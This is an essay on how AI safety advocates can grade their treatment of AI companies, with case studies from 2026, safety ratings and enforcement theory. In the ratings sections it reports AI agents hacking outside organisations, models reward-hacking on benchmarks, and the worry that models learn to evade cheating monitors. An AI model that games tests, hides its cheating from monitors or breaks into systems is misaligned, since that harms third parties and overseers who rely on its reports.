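# How a coalition for AI safety can treat developers, regulators and deployers differently

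## The coalition and the actors it deals with

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control over the most capable systems. The people and organisations that pursue it form a loose coalition, acting together for safer AI while keeping separate interests. Each group must decide whom to work with, whom to press and whom to oppose. It may help a company design a safety test, campaign against the same company's lobbying, and leave alone a hospital that buys the company's software. Graded treatment means dealing with actors by degrees, from joint work to open opposition. It raises three questions: how a group should decide what treatment an actor gets, whether the coalition can survive its members' choices, and what happens to the actors it excludes.

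### Developers, deployers and regulators

A developer trains AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier developer because its models are among the most capable. A deployer puts a model to use. The US Defense Department is a large deployer. *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, reports that the department entered into agreements for "lawful operational use" with eight companies in spring 2026. A regulator makes or enforces rules on AI. The term includes legislatures, such as New York's, which has passed a safety law for frontier developers.

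Many organisations hold several of these roles. Google trains the Gemini models, builds them into its own search engine, sells AI to the Defense Department and lobbies the governments that regulate it. In 2026 its AI division also signed a voluntary agreement to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, examine its models. Within the federal government, the Commerce Department tests models and the Defense Department buys them. A campaigner can therefore oppose Google's lobbying but want it to keep its testing agreement, or trust the Commerce Department as a tester while distrusting the Defense Department as a customer.

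### Who belongs to the coalition

PauseAI, a volunteer movement with an organised presence in more than 15 countries, makes the most far-reaching demand, a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue for asking for one simple thing because a movement cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies. They treat the pause as an instrument and say PauseAI would back a better one if it emerged. They hope to supply voters. At their Brussels conference, a member of the European Parliament agreed with them but asked for more public support. The group is still small. It had spent under $600,000 in three years, and its largest protest drew 300 people in London.

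In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) draft a treaty that would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans in every domain, and verify compliance. They believe it would work technically if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist.

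A much richer part of the coalition wants rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First, a political funding network, spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 midterm elections by its own count, and that ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June, and its backers include union members, AI safety researchers and progressives, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The coalition also has a conservative wing. Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, whom the podcaster Liron Shapira interviewed in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, recruit Republicans, parents and faith leaders through the Alliance for Secure AI. Humans First, a campaign group, got more than 60 allies of President Trump to sign a letter urging the government to vet every AI model before release.

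In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a milder request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and signatories' comments differ. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Someone who wants a halt and someone who only wants the option of one could both sign this text, so the number of names is weak evidence of agreement on anything stronger.

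A small number of funders pay for much of the research and advocacy. The largest is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has directed more than $530 million to work on AI risk since 2016. These figures come from *A guide to the AI tribes* by Justen, whose employer receives money from Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic, though the stake reportedly went to a separate nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic. Groups that depend on Coefficient Giving's money therefore have some reason to be careful about how they judge Anthropic, whether or not any has softened a judgment because of that money.

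Sympathetic lawmakers want both statutes and restraint by the companies. On September 3, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and third parties could verify it. The five signatories, who had sponsored the New York, Illinois and California laws, presented the framework as an addition to government action, arguing that AI was likely to move faster than governments could.

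Two months later one of the five, Scott Wiener of California, won a seat in the US House. Congress still cannot easily pass a strong law. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, while overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, an override would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Three Republican senators, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, have been leaders in the push for AI legislation. In the July before the election, Public First Action, a nonprofit related to Public First, announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress with a reputation for supporting "AI security and accountability", the Arizona Capitol Times reported.

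The coalition also deals with companies that ask for regulation, and Anthropic is the clearest case. In February 2026 it announced $20 million for Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). By November the total for groups connected with Public First had reached about $40 million, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico investigation. Anthropic therefore funds the coalition and is one of the companies whose conduct the coalition wants to change. The heads of several rival developers also called for a slowdown in September.

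### Where its members differ

Even people who support a global pause disagree about what to do in the meantime. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a pause, argued against "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), his name for the position that companies and employees should be pressed to stop on their own. He considered a worldwide pause the best outcome but thought it probably would not happen. In that case, he argued, safety will depend on having careful companies and employees at the frontier, and those are the ones SURA would persuade to leave.

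Zvi, another blogger who favours a pause, accepted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that a sensible strategy prepares both for a pause and for the failure to get one. But he replied that people who resign and raise the alarm make a pause more likely, and that it is unclear whether a reasonable number of resignations and warnings would damage the fallback plan at all. The disagreement depends largely on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe without a pause. Alexander gave a really good version of the fallback plan a chance of success above 90%, which Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called "extremely wild". If Habryka is right, careful employees protect very little by staying in their jobs.

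The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* sets out two approaches organisations can take to developers: persuading them to stop advancing capabilities, or keeping the most responsible ones in the lead. The second requires deciding which developers are the most responsible. Some in the coalition would name Anthropic, but others, including the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, reject its claim to be a safe company.

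AI ethics researchers partly belong to the coalition and partly oppose it. They study harms that AI already causes, such as biased facial recognition, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and some regard talk of extinction as a distraction. When safety advocates circulated open letters in 2023 comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, nearly all critics objected that the letters neglected current problems, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). Both groups want to hold developers accountable, but a law on biased hiring software would have little in common with a law limiting the training of superintelligent systems.

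The coalition's newest allies are people angry about data centres, the large computing sites that train and run AI models. In 44 of the 45 local votes with complete counts in November 2026, residents backed new restrictions or rejected new developments. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that this anger merged with safety concerns in the summer, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. She also said that the more technocratic safety advocates were hesitant to deal with Senator Bernie Sanders or the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and unsure whether a mass movement would do damage. They have some reason to doubt that the two causes fit together. People near a building site complain mostly about noise, electricity bills and environmental damage, and the Center for AI Safety notes that developers can build elsewhere or improve their algorithms without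 adding computing power.

The new allies also disagree with one another. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, appeared together in Washington in September. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* recounts that Sanders called for an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI. They can campaign together for restrictions at home, but they would be divided over a treaty.

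### The opponents

The best-funded opposition is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants one federal law that overrides the states' AI laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. NDTV Profit puts the network's spending at $54 million or more. Gage's figures are $27.9 million for this side and $44.4 million for the safety and populist committees, and they differ from NDTV Profit's because they count only independent expenditures in federal filings.

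Its supporters believe that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies from new ones, and that rules at home help China. Justen reports two further arguments from the same camp: governments could use AI rules as instruments of control, and people would die during a delay whom faster medical progress would have saved. A coalition that takes money from one of the largest developers should consider the worry about established companies. The harm from delay is also real, and the two sides differ mainly over whether AI is dangerous enough to justify that harm. President Trump has rejected a slowdown because China would catch up. China's foreign ministry has called the American companies' appeals "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

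Some critics, such as the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject predictions of both utopia and doom. They see AI as a transformative but normal technology, like electricity.

Companies are also hard to classify as friends or opponents. While OpenAI's president was funding Leading the Future, its chief scientist and chief research officer signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The AI Daily Brief, OpenAI also joined Nvidia and Microsoft in signing an open letter that asked the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, and Anthropic did not sign it. Before a group decides how to treat OpenAI, it has to decide whether it is responding to the company's policy, its president's donations or its researchers.

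### A movement without a membership list

People join this coalition by turning up, and nobody can expel them. Justen describes the camps in AI politics as "tribes", whose members share beliefs, a sense of camaraderie, and some events, funders and online forums. PauseAI refuses to ally with anyone it expects to foster violence, but it cannot keep such people away from the cause. It does not control its own name either, since PauseAI US is a separate organisation with different leaders and a different approach. When the newsletter Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in 2025, PauseAI had to write in to say that it was not "anti-AI".

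A formal club has a list of members, conditions for joining, benefits reserved for members, and usually a way to remove members who break the rules. The campaigners have no such club, but parts of the coalition want developers or states to form one. The pacing framework that Bores and colleagues proposed would be a club of companies, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would be a club of states. CAISI's testing agreements are only partly a club, because the five developers that take part do so voluntarily.

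Whether a coalition is a club or a movement affects what it can promise. A club can apply one rule to every company and keep its word when a company complies. In a movement, each group sets its own conditions, so a developer that satisfies one group may still face a protest from another and has less reason to comply. But this independence also gives the movement some protection, because if a company wins over one group, the others can keep objecting.

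The type of coalition affects which evidence applies. Game theorists who study coalitions ask whether a member would gain by leaving and whether an outsider would gain by joining. Those questions have clear answers when joining and leaving are definite acts with known consequences, as under a treaty. The theory applies to campaigners only by analogy, because they can drift away, quarrel in public or start a new group.

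A club can exclude an outsider by denying it something it needs, such as shared safety research or access to a market. Campaigners can criticise a company, back its political opponents and urge its staff to resign, but they have more trouble excluding it, because it can usually find another group in the movement that is willing to talk.

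## How an actor's treatment is decided

Since nobody can bind the movement to one policy, each group in it has to decide for itself how to treat a company, an agency or a buyer of AI. Graded treatment is a rule for choosing a response from an ordered scale, based on the issue and what the group knows about the actor. Two companies with the same record on the same issue get the same response, and a company whose record changes may get a different one. A group that goes easy on a company because friends work there is not applying such a rule. Treatment is conditional if the actor also knows the rule, because it can then work out in advance how better conduct would change the response.

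### The scale of responses

The most cooperative response is to write law together. Anthropic helped shape SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, and commended the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, when it endorsed the bill. The next most cooperative response is public credit. On September 12, 2026, Representative Ted Lieu thanked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for "leadership on AI safety" after the company offered outside evaluators access. Neutral contact means exchanging information without approval or blame, as when a rater sends every company the same questionnaire.

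Criticism comes next. On the same day as Lieu's message, Representative Ro Khanna said the same announcement did not go nearly far enough, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). In a boycott, a group asks customers to stop buying or employees to stop working, so the calls for resignations that Scott Alexander opposed count as a boycott. A lawsuit asks a court to impose a cost or a duty. Exclusion denies the actor something it wants, such as a place in an agreement or access to a market. Senator Chris Van Hollen came close to asking for exclusion when he wrote that OpenAI should withdraw GPT-6 Astra from public use if it could not guarantee the model's safety.

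The order is rough, since a lawsuit over one contract clause may hurt a company less than a boycott. Some steps are also harder to reverse than others. A group can withdraw its thanks the next day, but a law it drafted with a company stays in force even if the company's conduct gets worse.

### Three choices behind a verdict

A company may be more careful than its rivals but less careful than safety requires. Whether a group calls such a company a partner depends on three choices, which people often make without saying so.

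A group can judge a company by what it does or by what it is. If the group thinks nobody should be building superintelligence, a frontier developer is an opponent whatever precautions it takes. This rule is easy to apply and hard to game, but it gives the company no reason to be more careful than its rivals. A group can also hold a company to a higher standard because of what it is. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz was angrier about a weak bill because it came from "the company purportedly existing to promote safety".

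An actor's conduct, where a group can observe it, is usually better evidence than its nationality. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine developers, and the three that failed were one American, one Chinese and one European company. Conduct still needs interpreting. The *AI Safety Index* attributes the grade of the Chinese developer Z.ai largely to China's regulatory environment. Good conduct that the law compels is useful evidence of how Z.ai will behave under today's rules, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if the rules lapsed.

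A group must also choose between a relative standard, which compares the company with its rivals, and an absolute one, which compares it with what safety requires. The AI law researcher Charlie Bullock applied both standards to a draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in October 2026. He gave the company some credit for proposing "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", which was more than other frontier developers had done. But he found the draft weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought new bills should go further than that one. His absolute standard still relied on another bill, which Mowshowitz called a compromise.

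If a coalition judges companies only against each other, it will always treat the most careful one as a partner, even if safety practices get worse across the industry. Anthropic kept first place in the July ratings even though it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. A coalition that looked only at the ranking would have missed this retreat. With an absolute standard it would notice, but every company may fail that standard, and the coalition would then treat careful and careless companies the same way. It can use the absolute standard to decide what to demand, and the relative one to decide which companies to press first and which to thank.

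The remaining choice is whether to judge each actor as a whole or issue by issue. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, judged Anthropic's draft bill piece by piece. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) reports that the group welcomed the access the bill gave evaluators, but objected that developers could write and relax their own safety criteria. The group also opposed how broadly the federal bill would override state laws.

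Judging a company issue by issue is more accurate than giving it a single verdict, and it stops the company from offsetting a bad act with an unrelated good one. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, yet the panel behind the July ratings criticised its "questionable military engagements". A group could credit the refusal and condemn the engagements. But some decisions require a single verdict, such as whether an engineer should take a job at Anthropic or whether an organisation should accept the company's money.

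### Calvin and Amodei on Anthropic

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill had angered safety advocates, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Anthropic had defended it. On October 19, 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company was still not engaging with the heart of the issue. Amodei answered two days later in a long post, which had more than 800,000 views by the time Constantin (2026) described it in *I take responsibility*.

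Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out Calvin's nine complaints. Four concern how fast Anthropic is building:

- a team to design its own chips
- deals for $500 billion of computing power
- heavy use of computing power inside the company to speed up AI research
- the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks

In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as models grow more dangerous, Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. It was also the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

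The last three concern Anthropic's dealings with government. Anthropic sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, saying that a misconfiguration best explained incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. After the White House's AI accords, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It also circulated the draft bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

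Amodei replied with nine acts of his own, all from the past year, which he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer:

- It helped to pass SB 53 and argued for a stronger version.
- It filters biological questions so strictly that biologists joke about it and rivals use it in their sales pitches.
- It had its Mythos-class models in February but held back general release until June, when better safeguards against cyberattacks were ready.
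- It published a policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
- It clashed with the Defense Department.
- It supported export controls.
- It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control.
- It publishes long reports on its models.
- It contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Amodei called the first four items on Calvin's list ordinary business and defended the changed safety rules as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better. The two men largely agreed on what the company had done but differed over how to judge it, so further research into its record would probably not have settled the argument.

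Mowshowitz thinks Calvin's basic question was what Anthropic even is. A group that opposes frontier development as such would give the chips and the computing deals more weight than anything else on either list. It would give little weight to Amodei's reply, because each item in it describes a more careful way of doing what the group opposes. A group that judges Anthropic only on conduct that sets it apart from other frontier developers would drop most of the first four complaints, since those developers are also buying computing power on a huge scale. It would then weigh about five complaints against nine sacrifices.

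Amodei chose examples of acts that hurt Anthropic commercially. That harm is decent evidence of motive, because a company that cared only about profit would avoid such acts. Mowshowitz discounts this evidence somewhat, since he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. The harm is weaker evidence of safety, because the four-month delay of Mythos may have used up much of Anthropic's lead, as Amodei said, and still have been too short.

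The choice of standard also affects how much individual items count. Amodei's reply looks strongest on a relative standard. In 2025 Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, while OpenAI reportedly used legal threats against the law's supporters, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI has been dropping its support for export controls. Calvin's complaint about the abandoned commitment to stop carries little weight on this standard, because three rivals weakened their commitments too. On an absolute standard it may be the most serious item, since a promise to stop matters most when a company has the most to lose by stopping.

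People who apply an absolute standard can still disagree, because they must estimate how much care would be enough. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI. If that is right, a careful enough company might meet the standard. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic looks great if its methods can solve the problems, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if they cannot.

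When Amodei wrote that his list far outweighed Calvin's, he assumed that everything the company does should be weighed together. A group that judges each issue separately would not weigh biological filtering against the draft bill. It could work with Anthropic on biology while opposing it on preemption and criticising its research spending. It would still have to decide how broadly to define each issue. If it treats state and federal legislation as separate issues, it would judge SB 53 and the draft bill separately. If it treats all frontier AI legislation as one issue, it would give Anthropic less credit for helping to pass SB 53, because Anthropic's own draft would have overridden similar state requirements.

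Anthropic's position then changed. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei was opposing broad preemption by late November. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that he also announced a delay of at least six weeks in that training, but still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A group that judges conduct by issue should therefore have softened its treatment of Anthropic on preemption, while a group that wants a pause had less reason to soften.

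### How raters score companies and models

Few campaigners can examine nine companies themselves, so many will rely on public ratings such as the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition, the fourth, covers 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best from A to F, using scales based on absolute levels of performance. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade.

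| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | No |
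| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

Each actor gets a single overall grade, in which strengths can offset weaknesses. Each of the top three companies got its best grade for information sharing and its worst for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A group that cares mainly about extinction should use the existential safety grade instead of the overall one.

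Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, tests models instead of companies. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, has 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which is when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) cheats to get a good score without doing the work. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. At the high end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time.

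So OpenAI and Anthropic swap the top two places between the two ratings. The ratings disagree more about Google. It came third of nine in the Index, but one of its models cheated more often than the model from xAI, which the panel gave a failing grade. The ratings differ mainly because they measure different things. Only four of the Index's 37 indicators are scores on safety benchmarks, and most of the others concern documents, procedures, commitments and corporate structure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* therefore recommends the Index for comparing how vendors govern themselves, and warns against reading it as a ranking of products. The ratings also cover different dates, since the panel saw no evidence from after early June.

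Gray Swan's own tests also rank models differently from one another. On prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7% on the same test. A hospital that lets an agent read incoming email should care more about this result than about cheating, while a software firm may have more reason to care about cheating.

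Raters trying to measure the same trait get different results. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, ranked Opus 5.5 first with a cheating rate of 11%, compared with Gray Swan's 4.1%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second at 39%, ahead of every OpenAI model in the test. Both raters ranked Grok near the bottom. A group can treat the gap between the best and worst models as fairly reliable, but should be much more careful about the order of the leaders.

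One reason for that caution is that a single awkward scenario could account for the whole gap between OpenAI and Anthropic if Gray Swan's 25 scenarios count equally. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would then score 4%. One scenario could not account for the gap between 4% and 51%. The institute keeps individual experts' grades in the Index confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's lead of 0.38 points reflects broad agreement or one generous grader.

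Both raters also have interests that could affect their ratings. Gray Swan (2026) funds its own public tests, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest, but it does private evaluations for AI developers. It built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which has models in the rankings. An Nvidia model did worst on prompt injection, at 94.3%, but that is little evidence about bias in the joint benchmarks, because the prompt injection test is not one of them. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI, and companies score higher on one of its indicators if they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The founder of Encode, Calvin's organisation, sits on the institute's panel.

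### Errors in the evidence

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering is also one of the 37 indicators. Ten of the indicators fall under information sharing, so a company can raise its score by publishing more without making its models safer. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

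Disclosure can also count against a company. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google reported similar break-ins by Gemini. A coalition that only counted admitted incidents would give companies a reason not to look for them. It would do better to record who found each incident and how long the company took to report it.

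Companies may also tune their models to the score. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises the company's advice on evaluations, including its warning that many are easy to manipulate. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but would fail a user in crisis. Anthropic has an interest in how others test its models, but the example holds regardless. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, raises the worse problem that training may teach models to evade the monitors that watch for cheating. A low cheating rate could then mean either that a model rarely cheats or that it hides its cheating well.

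Cheating makes capability measurements less reliable too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. A model that passes a hard test by finding a loophole looks more capable than it is, and a developer or regulator may then misjudge which precautions it needs.

### The cost of a wrong verdict

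A group that relies on such evidence will sometimes mistake an opponent for a partner. It then lends the company its reputation and may help a weak bill become the starting point for negotiation. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) feared that Anthropic's draft would become such a starting point. If the group instead mistakes a partner for an opponent, it can lose the company's support for a law like SB 53 and weaken the people inside the company who argued for caution.

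A made-up example shows how these harms should affect the choice. Let p be the probability that a company is a partner on some issue. Suppose that drafting a law with the company does the group 10 units of harm if the company turns out to be an opponent, that openly opposing it does 6 units if it turns out to be a partner, and that neither does any harm otherwise. Polite criticism does 2 units of harm either way, because it is a little too harsh for a partner and a little too soft for an opponent. The expected harm is 10(1 − p) for drafting, 6p for opposition and 2 for criticism, so criticism is the best response when p is between 1/3 and 4/5. The middle of the scale therefore suits actors the group is unsure about, and better evidence is worth seeking mainly when it could move p past one of those limits.

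The harm from misjudging a company also varies from group to group. An organisation that writes bills has much to lose by trusting a false partner, because its mistakes can end up in statute. A protest group with no access to the company loses little by opposing a real partner. Both could read the same ratings, agree on p and still reasonably treat the company differently.

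## Rewarding and penalising conduct

Even a correct judgement of a company influences its conduct only if the group treats the company better when it behaves well than when it does not. A company has nothing to lose by skipping a safeguard if the group will treat it as a partner regardless, and nothing to gain by adding one if the group will oppose it regardless. A group that criticises or publicly credits a company as its conduct changes can therefore have more influence than one that sues it every year whatever it does.

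### A worked example

Game theorists study this problem with repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and can respond to what happened earlier. Suppose a company can gain g once by skipping a safeguard, perhaps because it can then release a model a month early. Good standing with a group or a regulator is worth v to the company in each period. If it skips the safeguard, it loses that standing for the next T periods and then gets it back. A benefit one period away is worth only d times as much to the company as the same benefit today, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The company keeps the safeguard if

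g ≤ v(d + d² + … + d^T)

Let g be 5, v be 2 and d be 0.9. If the company loses its standing for three periods, its total loss is 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 4.88. This is slightly less than the 5 it gains by skipping the safeguard, so it skips it. A fourth period raises the loss to 6.19, and the company complies.

This assumes that the group detects every breach. If it detects only half of them, the company's expected loss from a breach halves, and the company complies only if the penalty lasts at least eight periods. Longer penalties can make up for poor detection only up to a point, because the company gives little weight to the distant future. Even if it lost its standing permanently, it would lose only 18, so no penalty of this kind works if the group detects fewer than about 28% of breaches.

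Wrongful penalties also weaken the incentive to comply. If the group catches half of all breaches but wrongly penalises one in ten compliant companies, complying lowers a company's risk of a penalty by only 40 percentage points, and the penalty has to last twelve periods to deter breaches. A group that relies on noisy safety ratings should expect to miss some breaches and to penalise some compliant companies.

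The example's result is most sensitive to its assumptions about the company. With a discount factor of 0.7, even a permanent loss of standing reduces the company's payoff by only 4.67, which is less than the gain. A developer that expects rivals to settle the AI race within a few years might well discount the future that steeply. The company may also be tempted more than once. If it could gain 5 in every period by skipping safeguards, it would permanently give up a standing worth 2 per period. Cutting corners to keep up with rivals is probably closer to this case than to a single lapse.

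Campaigners often have little to offer or withhold, so their approval is worth little to a company, and it is worth even less if another group will praise the company anyway. They can make it worth more by agreeing on common conditions, or by persuading a regulator or a large customer to apply them. They also have to restore their approval once a company meets the conditions. If a group never forgives, a company that has lost its approval is in the same position as a permanent opponent. The company must also believe that the group will act on its threat. A developer may doubt this if the group drafts bills with it, because the developer knows the group would lose some influence by breaking off contact.

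### The enforcement pyramid

Scholars of regulation have worked on the same problem for decades, mostly outside AI. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and become harsher only if a company refuses to comply. They drew the responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, where most cases should end, followed by warnings, fines, criminal penalties and, at the top, loss of the company's licence. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates. The threat of the harshest penalty, which they called the "benign big gun", gives companies a reason to respond to persuasion, and the regulator should seldom have to carry it out.

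The pyramid resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move. The pyramid also spares willing companies an early punishment that might make them defiant. But Baldwin and Black (2007) argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* that regulators should respond to more than a firm's willingness to comply, including how the firm operates and understands its situation, the institutions around it, and how well the regulation itself is performing. For example, an AI developer may break a rule because it does not understand why its model misbehaves, and a bigger fine would not give it that understanding.

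Responsive regulation was popular long before anyone tested it much. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, noted that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole, and that it could mean two things. One version is tit for tat, and the other follows restorative justice, which tries to repair the harm and get the offender to accept responsibility. A test of the enforcement pyramid therefore has to specify whether the regulator is supposed to change a company's calculations or its attitude.

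For *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) observed inspectors at work, interviewed them and ran a survey. They found that inspectors treated comparable cases differently and faced obstacles to using the style they thought best. Companies also tended to see inspectors' conduct as more coercive than the inspectors intended.

These findings concern one Dutch agency, but there is some reason to expect a political movement to do worse. Independent campaign groups lack the shared employer and rulebook that inspectors have, and an AI company may take criticism that one group considers mild as part of a general attack.

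Allan Fels, who chaired Australia's competition regulator, used the media aggressively against businesses that broke the law, and opinion on the tactic was sharply divided. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen argued that both sides relied on an overly simple theory, one based purely on deterrence and the other purely on cooperation. AI campaigners disagree in much the same way about whether to embarrass companies or work with them, and the pyramid is an attempt to combine the two approaches.

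### How companies respond to ratings

A campaign group usually cannot fine or license companies, so studies of public ratings are closer to its situation. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied several hundred companies that received environmental ratings from KLD, an agency whose ratings helped investors choose socially responsible firms. KLD had expanded its coverage, so they could compare newly rated companies with others. They expected poor ratings to have the most effect on firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving.

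Poorly rated firms tended to cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The same article reports that Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found that rated firms cut emissions further when more of their peers were also rated. Rated peers could also influence unrated firms. So a rater may achieve more by covering a whole industry than by concentrating on one company, even the worst one.

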